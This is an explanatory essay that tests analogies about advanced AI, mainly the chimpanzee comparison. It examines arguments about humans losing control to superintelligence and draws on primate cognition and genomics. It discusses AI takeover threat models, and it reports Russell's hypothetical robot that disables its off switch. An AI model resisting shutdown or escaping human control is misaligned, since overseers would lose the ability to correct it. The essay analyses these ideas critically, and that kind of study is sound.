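# Analogies for advanced AI: chimpanzees, alien embryos and early cars, and how far each can be trusted

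## Three comparisons and six checks for an argument from analogy

Nobody has built a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human at almost all intellectual work. People who argue about how powerful AI will become, and how fast, therefore reason from familiar things. The Institute for Law & AI's survey *AI is Like…* lists 55 such comparisons, including AI as a brain, a tool, a weapon and an alien. Three comparisons bear on where the technology is heading: with chimpanzees, with the embryo of an unknown creature, and with the first cars. People use each to support a different conclusion.

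The chimpanzee comparison is about how powerful AI could become. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, with bodies and brains on the same general plan. Yet humans have farms, cities and spacecraft, and whether chimpanzees survive in the wild now depends largely on what humans decide. The argument is that a superintelligence would have as great an advantage over us as we have over chimpanzees. Writers have built several distinct arguments on this comparison, and some are more about the speed of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, than about AI's eventual power.

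Comparing today's AI to an alien embryo makes a point about uncertainty. A biologist who finds a living embryo of an unknown species cannot tell from its size and behaviour whether it will grow into something like a mouse or something like a whale. If AI is at a similar stage, its current faults are a poor guide to its mature form. This conclusion is more modest than the chimpanzee one, because it gives no reason to expect that AI will become very powerful, only a reason not to be sure that it won't.

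The comparison with early cars is about growth from weak beginnings. The first cars were slow, expensive and unreliable, and many people took them for toys. A few decades later, cars had replaced horses on city streets. People usually bring up this history to argue that AI's silly mistakes don't show it will never matter much. Some go further and treat the similarity as a sign that AI will follow the same path.

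### How an argument from analogy works

All three arguments have a form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out. A familiar source case resembles the target case, here advanced AI, in certain known respects. The source case also has some further feature, and the conclusion is that the target case has that feature too, or a similar one. In the chimpanzee argument, the source case is humans and chimpanzees, the shared feature is a wide gap in intelligence, and the inferred feature is that the more intelligent side controls what happens to the other.

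True premises do not guarantee the conclusion of an argument from analogy, and no one has found a formal rule that separates good analogies from bad ones. Counting similarities does not work, and sharing a logical structure is not enough. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

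Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, offered a better test in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces her simplest example, a table that might be drawn up by someone wondering whether there are humans on the moon. The last column adds her terms for each row.

| Earth | Moon | Hesse's term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| spherical | spherical | positive analogy (a known similarity) |
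| atmosphere | no atmosphere | negative analogy (a known difference) |
| humans | ? | neutral analogy (not yet known) |

Reading across the rows gives similarities and differences, which Hesse called horizontal relations. Reading down a column gives vertical relations, the connections among features within one case, such as the dependence of human life on air. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, and she rejected an argument if the target lacked something essential to the causal story in the source. The moon argument fails because humans need an atmosphere and the moon lacks one. Humans do not need a spherical planet, so adding more irrelevant similarities (both bodies have gravity, both move in orbits) would not rescue the argument. The missing atmosphere is a disanalogy, meaning a difference between source and target that affects the conclusion. Hesse applied the same standard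 to physics, where an analogy with flowing fluid had guided the theory of heat conduction. Fluid is conserved as it flows, and she held that the analogy was no longer acceptable once physicists learned that heat is not.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner came to a similar view by asking how people understand comparisons. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) starts with the remark that a battery is like a reservoir. Both store energy and release it to power something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but the comparison would work just as well if the reservoir were square. On her account, people discard the attributes of the objects and carry over the relations between them. They favour relations that belong to a connected system, held together by higher-order relations such as "causes". She called this preference the systematicity principle.

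Gentner's best illustration is the comparison of the atom to the solar system. The sun is more massive than a planet and also hotter, and the two facts have the same grammatical form. People apply only the first to the nucleus and the electron, because mass belongs to a system with attraction, distance and orbit, in which changing one changes the others, and temperature is not part of that system. When two things look alike but share no relations, as a sunflower and the sun do, she calls this a "mere appearance match".

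Surface resemblance strongly affects which comparisons people remember. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino, who asked people to argue persuasively about a new situation that had the same underlying structure as a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the new situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film in their argument. When it did not, 30% did. A comparison may therefore come to mind easily because of surface resemblance, so the ease of thinking of it is weak evidence that it is sound.

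Neither theory gives a complete test. Systematicity does not distinguish factors that help the outcome from factors that hinder it. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is frozen today, so it matches Antarctica more fully than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. The principle therefore gives more support to life on Mars today than to life back then, even though cold counts against life. Hesse's causal requirement is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. He knew of no cause connecting them to a thirteenth, the attraction of electricity to metal points, but he correctly predicted that lightning would have it too and called for an experiment. A strong correlation can therefore be enough to justify a test.

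Bartha has proposed a revision of Hesse's account that keeps most of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, an arguer must show a clear connection in the source case between the shared features and the inferred one, and no critical difference between the cases can prevent that connection from holding in the target. For claims about what a technology or an animal will do, the connection is nearly always a causal mechanism.

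### Explaining a claim and supporting it

Teachers compare electric current to water in a pipe, with voltage as the pressure. The comparison helps students understand resistance, but it isn't why physicists accept Ohm's law. In this explanatory use, an analogy shows what a claim means or that the claim is possible.

In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as treatments for spasms and noticed that one of them, meperidine, made mice curve their tails into an S. Until then only morphine had produced that effect. He inferred that meperidine might also kill pain, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed this. This is evidential use, in which the analogy gives a reason to think a claim true or likely. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* makes a related distinction between conceptual and predictive analogies.

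The same sentence can describe a claim or support it, and speakers slide between the two uses without noticing. "AI may stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees" conveys what kind of gap the speaker has in mind, and the existence of humans and chimpanzees proves that one species can hold such power over another. The listener still needs a reason to think AI will open a gap of that kind. Matthew Barnett objects to most AI risk analogies largely because of this shift between uses. Even a comparison offered only as a description can change opinions. The Institute for Law & AI cites a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned more towards law-and-order policies, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures, though a majority in both groups still favoured law and order.

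An analogy can also provide weak evidence. Darwin thought that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", enough to justify asking how many facts the hypothesis could explain. That is a respectable use of an analogy, and the chimpanzee, embryo and car analogies may each give the same slight support to a hypothesis about advanced AI.

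A single case can show that something could happen, but showing that it usually happens takes more cases. The car shows that a machine people took for a toy can change the world. To estimate how often that happens, forecasters need a reference class, a group of past cases whose record they use to predict a new one. Here, the class is every invention that people took for a toy, including the forgotten ones.

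### The six checks

The points above reduce to six things to do with any argument from analogy about AI.

1. Write the exact claim. A difference between two things matters or does not depending on the point at issue. David Manheim had argued that biological risk is a poor analogy for AI risk, and a critic replied that it makes no sense to weigh likenesses against differences in general: two men may be nearly identical for a discussion of the heart and far apart in their taste in movies. Manheim answered that people were in fact using the comparison carelessly. If he was right about that, it is one more reason to make them write the claim down.
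2. Check the facts of the source case. An argument from chimpanzees can be no better than the primatology in it.
3. Name the mechanism that produced the outcome there.
4. Ask whether that mechanism operates in AI, or in whatever the target case happens to be.
5. Try a rival analogy that fits equally well. In lawsuits over AI image generators, plaintiffs have compared the models to collage tools that store compressed copies of artists' work. Others prefer an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture and keeps no copy. The two comparisons point to opposite verdicts on copyright, and what separates them is a technical fact about what the models store.
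6. Restate the claim without the analogy, and say what evidence would change it. If nothing remains once the comparison is gone, the comparison was the whole argument.

### The checks applied to a drug

Researchers rely on analogy whenever they infer a drug's effect in people from its effect in mice. In the notorious case of thalidomide, companies sold the drug from the 1950s as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In 1961 two independent reports identified it as a cause of severe birth defects, and it harmed more than 10,000 people. Someone could argue by analogy that because thalidomide does not deform the young of pregnant mice, it will not deform human babies.

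The first check is the exact wording of the claim, which matters a great deal in animal research. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 367 treatments for 54 human diseases. Among treatments with at least five animal studies, positive results in animals and in clinical studies agreed 86% of the time. Yet of the treatments that had had at least ten years to get from animal studies to regulatory approval, only 5% were approved. So "it will show some benefit in a human study" and "it will become an approved medicine" are very different predictions to draw from the same result in mice. For thalidomide, the exact claim to check is that an ordinary dose taken in early pregnancy will not cause malformed limbs in the child.

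Mice do resist thalidomide. Doses as high as 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight have not produced the syndrome in them, while 0.5 milligrams per kilogram is enough to cause it in humans, according to *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy*. The evidence is weaker for pigs and bush babies, because the original studies behind the belief that they are resistant had samples of four.

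For more than half a century, nobody knew how thalidomide causes birth defects. *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4* (Donovan, An and colleagues, 2018) identified a likely mechanism. Thalidomide attaches to cereblon, a protein that helps select other proteins for the cell to destroy. The researchers treated human embryonic stem cells for five hours with thalidomide or one of two close chemical relatives, then measured about 10,000 proteins. Only SALL4, which regulates genes in the developing limb, fell significantly with all three drugs. People born with one faulty copy of the SALL4 gene have defects so similar that doctors have mistaken them for thalidomide cases. The drug leaves SALL4 intact in mice because mouse cereblon has a different amino acid at one critical position and mouse SALL4 differs where cereblon would bind.

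Humans have neither protection. When the researchers put human cereblon into mouse cells, mouse SALL4 still survived the drug. When they changed five amino acids in mouse SALL4 to the human versions and put it into human cells, thalidomide destroyed it. So whatever mice and people share in the way of organs and body plan, the thing that keeps mouse pups healthy is absent in us, and the inference fails. (Donovan and colleagues allow that only genetic work in primates or rabbits could settle SALL4's exact role.)

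A doctor in 1960 could not have known any of this. The most useful check for someone in that position is the rival analogy, because it requires no knowledge of the mechanism. A rabbit is about as good a stand-in for a human as a mouse is, and thalidomide deforms the young of rabbits and harms those of many primates. The bush baby is a primate, and so more closely related to us than the rabbit is, but it appears to be resistant. It has the same amino acid as the mouse at the critical position in cereblon, which is a better guide here than how closely the species is related to us. It is unclear how chickens and zebrafish fit this pattern, because they also have the mouse's amino acid, yet researchers have reported limb and fin defects in them at concentrations about 40 times the likely peak in human blood.

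Trying a second animal also guards against the opposite error. Compactin, the first statin, did not work in rats, which have very little of the LDL cholesterol that statins reduce. Rather than abandon the drug, its discoverer Akira Endo and his colleagues went on to test it in dogs, hens and rabbits, as the review *Statins* recounts.

Without the mouse, the thalidomide claim is that at ordinary doses the drug does not destroy any protein that a human embryo needs to form its limbs. Tests on human cells bear directly on that claim, as would a cluster of affected births. Where no such test exists, only the reference class remains, and for harmful effects it is discouraging. *Six decades of evidence*, a 2026 letter by Filipova, Fox and colleagues, cites an earlier study in which rodents alone matched 43% of the toxic effects that drugs had in people, and other species 63%. Several of the people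 who wrote it work for groups that oppose animal experiments, though the figures are not their own. The letter also points out that all such records leave out drugs that researchers dropped after animal tests, so nobody knows how many of those would have been safe in people. The choice of class matters too. In the data of Ineichen and colleagues, the approval rate was 0% for mental health disorders, 1% for diseases of the circulatory system and 20% for cancer, though the mental health and cancer figures rest on just 16 and 15 treatments.

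## Four arguments inside the chimpanzee comparison

The claim that AI will stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees is too vague to judge. Humans have power over chimpanzees, are more intelligent than they are, pulled ahead of them after what may have been small changes to the brain, and do things no chimpanzee could follow, such as holding elections. Writers on AI have applied each of these facts to machines, making four separate arguments about control, headroom, speed and incomprehension.

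The four arguments are easy to confuse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made three of them in one 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* His example was Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned about 200 symbols. Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are. Bostrom argued that minor changes to the brain separate Kanzi from the physicist Ed Witten, that machine intelligence could go far beyond Witten, and that Kanzi's fate depended more on humans than on apes. The last point is plainly true, but it gives no reason to expect AI to improve quickly.

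### Control

The best-known name for this argument, the gorilla problem, comes from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Human Compatible* (2019). Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", Russell writes in a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*. The problem is whether humans can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. Bostrom had drawn the same parallel in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the Oxford Martin School's summary, the fate of the gorillas "depends more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves", and ours would come to depend on the machine.

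Written out, the argument is:

1. Humans decide the fate of chimpanzees and gorillas.
2. They can do this because they are more intelligent.
3. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than humans.
4. *Unstated:* greater intelligence would do for a machine over humans what it did for humans over apes.

Conclusion: a superintelligence would decide the fate of humans.

The second premise leaves out a good deal. Russell attributes our control over other species simply to intelligence. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short piece that shares its title with the later book, adds an intermediate step, in which brains made possible complex social organisation and the accumulation of technical and scientific advances. Whether the unstated premise is true depends on which of these factors gave humans control. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, points out that being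 the smarter animal is not enough in general, since chimpanzees live alongside leopards and are sometimes killed by them.

The argument does not need a single scale of intelligence. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than we do. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but that is "cold comfort" to animals that survive only because we let them. The question is whether a machine could have enough of whatever mixture of abilities gives humans control.

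The conclusion also doesn't settle whether any of this would be bad for us. Humans have hunted gorillas and also set up reserves for them. To get from control to catastrophe, Russell needs a premise about goals. He supplied one in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), where he wrote that AI might become "incredibly good at achieving something other than what we really want". A robot whose sole aim is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Gorillas provide no evidence for this reasoning, whether or not it is right.

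Neither Russell nor Bostrom thinks the loss of control is inevitable. Russell wants engineers to build machines that are uncertain about what humans want and so have a reason to let humans switch them off. Bostrom says we have an advantage the gorillas lacked, because "we get to make the first move". Both rely on a difference between the two cases, since nobody designed humans with the interests of gorillas in mind.

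The claim can also be made without apes, as Alan Turing did in 1951 in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He thought that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip our "feeble powers", and that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

### Headroom

The headroom argument is that humans are nowhere near the top of the range of possible intelligence. Its best-known illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes two diagrams. One is a line with the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right, which is roughly how intelligence looks in everyday life. The other is a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, Einstein just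 beside the village idiot, and nobody on the rest of the line to the right.

Yudkowsky says the line measures "brain-design-distance". He puts Einstein next to the village idiot because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them amount to "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee has all three structures too, so the list does not by itself show that the chimpanzee belongs further away. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, because he had been thinking of the right-hand side as the place for things like a planet-sized computer. Hofstadter would be correct if the line measured contributions to physics, but it does not measure achievement.

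The diagram assumes that there is something to the right of Einstein, so the evidence must come from elsewhere. Yudkowsky's examples are mostly from science fiction, and he admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. His better evidence is that humans are badly adapted to intellectual work. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration, even with trillions of synapses firing.

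Bostrom offers an argument from timing. In a line quoted on organism.earth, he suggests that we are "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", since we filled that niche by getting there first. If intelligence rose gradually among our ancestors, the first species to cross the threshold would probably be only just over it. In the 2015 talk he adds that computers have physical advantages over brains. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a transistor switches more than a billion times. Signals travel at up to 100 metres a second along nerve fibres and at the speed of light in a computer. A computer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull.

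1. Human minds, from the village idiot's to Einstein's, cover only a short stretch of the possible range.
2. Humans were the first species on Earth to build a technological civilisation, and so are probably close to the minimum it requires.
3. Machines escape the limits on speed and size that hold brains back.
4. *Unstated:* above the human level, better design, more speed and more size continue to produce much greater ability.

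Conclusion: minds much more intelligent than any human are possible.

The chimpanzee serves here only as a marker on the line that makes the human range look short. The premises include no dates, and Yudkowsky makes no claim in his essay about how quickly AI will move along the line.

### Speed

In his talk, Bostrom turns the same diagram into a forecast by adding an AI that moves along it. The AI starts at zero and takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach the chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. Then, "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten". He compares AI to a train that is likely to rush through the human station without stopping.

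Suppose the chimpanzee is at 30 on the line, the village idiot at 50 and Einstein at 51, and AI advances by one unit a year. AI then takes 20 years to get from chimpanzee to village idiot and one more to reach Einstein. If Einstein is instead at 90, where Hofstadter might put him, the last stage takes 40 years. The forecast therefore depends on where Einstein is placed, and also on AI advancing at a steady pace, measured by distance in brain design. There is no obvious reason why engineers who are not building brains should find equal distances on that line equally hard.

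The speed argument itself uses evolution. Bostrom says Kanzi's brain and Witten's are "basically the same thing", except that Witten's is somewhat larger and perhaps has a few tricks in its wiring. Only about 250,000 generations separate each of them from their last common ancestor, too few for complicated new machinery to evolve. Yet the changes took our lineage from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles. Yudkowsky defended a fast takeoff at much greater length in his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which began in 2008, and in his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Their collected exchange contains both.

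1. The brains of humans and other apes differ by relatively minor changes.
2. Those changes produced an enormous difference in power.
3. AI developers will make changes at least as large, in far less time than evolution took.
4. *Unstated:* the steep return on those changes is a general feature of intelligence at around this level, so AI will meet it too, and will meet it suddenly.

Conclusion: AI may go from below human level to far above it in a short time.

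The two parts of Bostrom's talk are in tension. If minor changes are enough to turn an ape's mind into a physicist's, it is odd that AI should need years of "really, really hard work" to get from the chimpanzee to the village idiot. Minor changes may still be hard to find, but then the next ones, which lead beyond Witten, may be hard to find too.

### Incomprehension

The last of the four arguments is that we would understand a superintelligence's plans about as well as a chimpanzee understands a parliament, where it sees primates sitting in rows and making noises. This is difficult to illustrate, because a human would have to think of any example of a plan that humans could not understand.

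Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, gets around this by putting the reader in the position of the more intelligent species. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he supposes that ants had somehow been able to make humans serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by those humans, whose instructions differ from one memoir to the next.

| What the humans do | What happens |
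| --- | --- |
| Fixed tasks, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Ants start dying of disease, and the humans never think of studying it |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and drop them next to colonies in order to spear them |
| Fixed tasks, with freedom to study in their spare time | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and carry on as before |
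| Only pass on information | The ants learn where food is, but nobody can explain infection to them |
| Only take actions that an ant would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the anthill unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, who stay on Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council of humans guesses, and some ants end up travelling at close to the speed of light |

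Several of these correspond to real proposals. The humans who only pass on information resemble an AI that is allowed to answer questions but not to act. The council resembles an AI that is uncertain about human preferences and infers them from behaviour, which is Russell's answer to the gorilla problem. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since an ant that could understand space travel would no longer be much like an ant.

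The anteater farm is the best of the seven because the ants could not have foreseen it, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. In the usual stories of AI going wrong, such as an AI turning everything into paperclips, a careful person could have seen the problem coming.

Written as premises, with the chimpanzee back in place:

1. Chimpanzees cannot understand human politics, however patiently someone explains it.
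2. The cause is a limit in their brains and not a lack of information.
3. A superintelligence would be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.
4. *Unstated:* some things that matter to its plans lie beyond anything humans could learn, even with language, mathematics and a patient AI as teacher.

Conclusion: humans could not follow a superintelligence's plans well enough to direct or check them.

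Conitzer assumes a gap as wide as the one between humans and ants, without trying to prove the third premise. He says the analogy is "very much broken" in other respects and uses it only to explain what such a gap would mean, which is a careful use of it. The choice of animal also matters. Kanzi learned symbols from human teachers, which no ant could do, so the ant version is a considerably stronger claim than the chimpanzee version.

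Conitzer also considers the possibility that AI will understand each subject only about as well as a talented person could after a lifetime of study. People could then still weigh in on its decisions, with effort and help. He thinks it unlikely that humans are close to an upper limit on understanding, given how recently we appeared. He takes more seriously the idea that language and culture let us keep learning without limit, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it. He mentions that physicists still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century.

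### The parable in the 2025 book

In the first chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, imagine gods playing a game in which each sponsors a family of living things. Two million years ago, the hominid-god announces that the game is nearly won. The others are puzzled, because hominids have no armour, claws or poison, and whales have larger brains. The redwood-god asks how an ape could reach the moon when nothing in its metabolism produces rocket fuel. A bacteria-god, who has been playing for billions of years, says, "Brains have not been that much of an advantage up until now." Scott Alexander quotes much of the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*.

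The story mainly supports the control argument, and it goes further than Russell's gorilla comparison by suggesting how control comes about. Hominids win by making things that are not part of their bodies, so gods who look only at bodies miss how they win. The story also includes some incomprehension, since the redwood-god cannot picture the route to the moon. It gives little support to the speed argument, because the hominid-god asks for two million years.

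The parable's weakness as evidence is that every reader knows who won. A god who had made the same boast on behalf of the whales would have been wrong, and two million years ago the other players could not have told from the board which boast to believe. The parable works better as a reply to people who say that a mind in a computer could never do anything in the physical world, because it shows that an onlooker's failure to imagine how something could happen is weak evidence that it can't.

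Alexander sums up the basic case for danger in similar terms: our advantage in intelligence let us replace chimpanzees and other animals, so "maybe AI will eventually replace us". He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue for a different step, that AI will not want what its makers intended. They support it with another comparison, in which evolution selected humans for reproduction but humans invented contraception. The gorilla problem lacks a premise about AI's goals, and they are right to argue for it separately.

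### Control without a leap

If AI took fifty years to pass from human level to superintelligence, with no sudden jump, the speed argument would fail but the control argument would be unaffected, because none of its premises is about time. The ape case was also slow. By Russell's dating, gorillas reached their present situation ten million years after their lineage split from ours.

Conversely, an AI might rise far above human level in a month and still defer to people, because its designers succeeded in building the kind of machine Russell wants. But speed would make that success less likely. In a passage quoted in a Cato Institute review, Russell writes that if an intelligence explosion came before anyone could control machines only slightly above human level, we would have "no time left" to solve the problem.

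Losing control of AI may not require much headroom above human intelligence. Conitzer describes an AI that understands the world less well than we do in some ways but outdoes us in speed, scale or engineering, and causes a disaster. Humans could understand such a system perfectly well and still lose to it. Headroom could also be vast without anyone ever building a mind that uses it. But both a leap far beyond human level and a mind we could not follow would require headroom.

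Critics of the 2025 book disagree with Yudkowsky about whether his arguments depend on fast takeoff. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complains that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and then relies on it, both in its fictional disaster and in the claim that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on it. Collier holds that without some radical discontinuity it is very hard to believe that doom is certain. The premises of the control argument do not include a sudden leap, so Yudkowsky is right about that argument. Collier has the stronger case on the single shot, because if AI improves gradually, engineers can make mistakes with weaker systems and learn from them. To defend that claim, Yudkowsky and Soares need either a leap or some other reason why those lessons would not carry over.

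## What separates humans from chimpanzees

The control argument assumes that humans decide the fate of apes because humans are more intelligent. This could mean that each human is born with a better brain. It could also mean that humans have cumulative culture, which is knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. This culture lets a person of ordinary ability use an antibiotic or a rifle without being able to make either. Applying the comparison to AI requires knowing which of the two gave humans their power, because that is the mechanism to look for in AI.

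### Brains

A human brain has a volume of roughly 1,350 cubic centimetres, and a chimpanzee's is a little under 400. Neurons are harder to count because their density varies so much between brain regions. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel solved this by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. Humans have about 86 billion neurons. That is about three times as many as gorillas and orangutans have, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, and the brains of those apes are no smaller than a chimpanzee's.

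The human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Her group has found little unusual about it apart from its total number of neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and that its cortex has the expected volumes of grey and white matter and the expected proportion of the brain's neurons.

Humans benefit from having a primate brain, because primates fit more neurons into a given volume than most mammals do. The African elephant's brain is about three times the size of ours and contains 257 billion neurons, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found in *The elephant brain in numbers* that 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement, which leaves about 6 billion for everything else. The human cortex alone has 12 to 16 billion, compared with 6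 to 11 billion in the cortex of elephants and whales, according to the review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. But humans may not have the most cortical neurons of any animal. In 2014, Mortensen and colleagues used a different method and counted about 37 billion in the long-finned pilot whale.

Neuron counts also don't measure how neurons connect. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* finds no sign of a human specialisation in the volume or cell numbers of the neocortex as a whole, and recommends looking at cell types and connection patterns instead. Bostrom's remark that Kanzi's brain and Ed Witten's are basically the same thing is therefore about half right. The two brains share the same plan, but Bostrom understated a threefold difference in size when he called Witten's "somewhat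 larger".

### What "98 per cent the same DNA" leaves out

People who think that only a small change separates apes from humans often cite the genome. The familiar figure comes from comparing the two genomes letter by letter wherever they match well enough to line up. In 2005 the first such comparison found a difference of 1.23% across 2.4 billion letters. *MUMmer4*, a paper describing alignment software, reports a difference of 1.93% across 2.78 billion of the human genome's about 3.1 billion letters. Both figures leave out DNA that has no clear match in the other species.

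*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) covers much more of the DNA that older comparisons skipped. The team sequenced six ape species and assembled 215 chromosomes from end to end without a gap. Between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome either failed to align or did not match one-to-one.

The range covers all the apes in the study, including orangutans and the siamang (a gibbon), and part of it reflects how hard it is for software to align repetitive DNA. It therefore does not mean that chimpanzees are only 80% the same as us. Many of the most divergent regions are repetitive stretches near the middles and ends of chromosomes. The genes are much more alike. The ape genomes contain 99.0 to 99.6% of the corresponding human genes, though each species has gained, duplicated or lost slightly more than 1,000 genes relative to ours.

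These percentages don't measure how different two brains are. Yoo and colleagues also list genes found only in humans that researchers associate with the evolution of the frontal cortex, such as *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*. Both arose when a stretch of DNA was copied, and a letter-by-letter comparison handles copies badly. So a tiny fraction of the genome may account for much of the difference between human and chimpanzee brains.

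The same genomes confirm some of the dates used in the AI arguments. Yoo and colleagues estimate that humans and chimpanzees split 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, which fits Bostrom's figure of 250,000 generations if a generation lasts a little under 25 years. Gorillas split off 10.6 to 10.9 million years ago, close to Russell's figure of ten million.

### What individuals can do

If human power came from better individual brains, a single human should outperform a single ape on the same problems. But an educated adult would also draw on a lifetime of culture. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) therefore tested children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not been to school. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 children in Germany, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. The table shows the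 percentage of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tracking a reward that changes places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Using a noise to work out where a reward is | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
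| Pointing to the cup with the reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Seeing what a person tried and failed to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did far better on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans do not start out generally smarter. They argued that children have special skills for learning from other people and use them to acquire everything else, from counting to reading maps. The researchers expected a child who grew up outside any human culture to develop few distinctively human abilities.

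The tie is less impressive than it looks. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, several times the toddlers' age. The tasks may also be too blunt to detect real differences. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on the same tasks, with much smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens on a similar set of tasks. If the battery doesn't distinguish chimpanzees from baboons, a tie between chimpanzees and children is weak evidence that they are equally good at physical reasoning.

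The line between social and physical skills isn't clear either. The children did better on all three groups of social tasks, and also on the three physical tasks about cause and effect that did not involve using a tool, although The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* describes them as better only at social learning. Herrmann and colleagues allow that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. In apes, social skill may not be a single ability. Discover Wildlife's *Researchers tested the cognitive ability of apes* reports more recent work by Bohn and others in which an ape's success on one task with social cues did not predict its success on another, whereas scores on non-social tasks were more closely correlated.

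Still, the gap between the children's 86% and the chimpanzees' 10% in learning from a demonstration is very large. The demonstrator was human, which may have favoured the children, though Herrmann and colleagues found no evidence in earlier studies that using an ape demonstrator made a significant difference on these social tasks.

### The chimpanzee who beat the students

In 2007 Inoue and Matsuzawa reported a test in which chimpanzees seemed to outperform humans. Five numerals appeared on a touchscreen, then white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals stayed visible for about two-thirds of a second, students and a young chimpanzee called Ayumu both got about 80% right, as Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown* describes. At 210 milliseconds the students fell to about 40%, while Ayumu stayed close to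 80%. Russell was probably referring to this result when he remarked that chimpanzees have better short-term memory than humans.

In the original comparison, Ayumu had practised over many sessions and the humans had not practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people on the task, who then matched Ayumu's accuracy. Cook and Wilson trained two students, who did substantially better than Ayumu. Jason Collins, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, calls Ayumu's performance impressive at first sight, "but that's about it". Four trained people is a small sample, and Matsuzawa has reported chimpanzees reaching about 80% with eight numerals, a harder version of the task than Silberberg and Kearns used. But the original comparison doesn't show that chimpanzees have the better memory.

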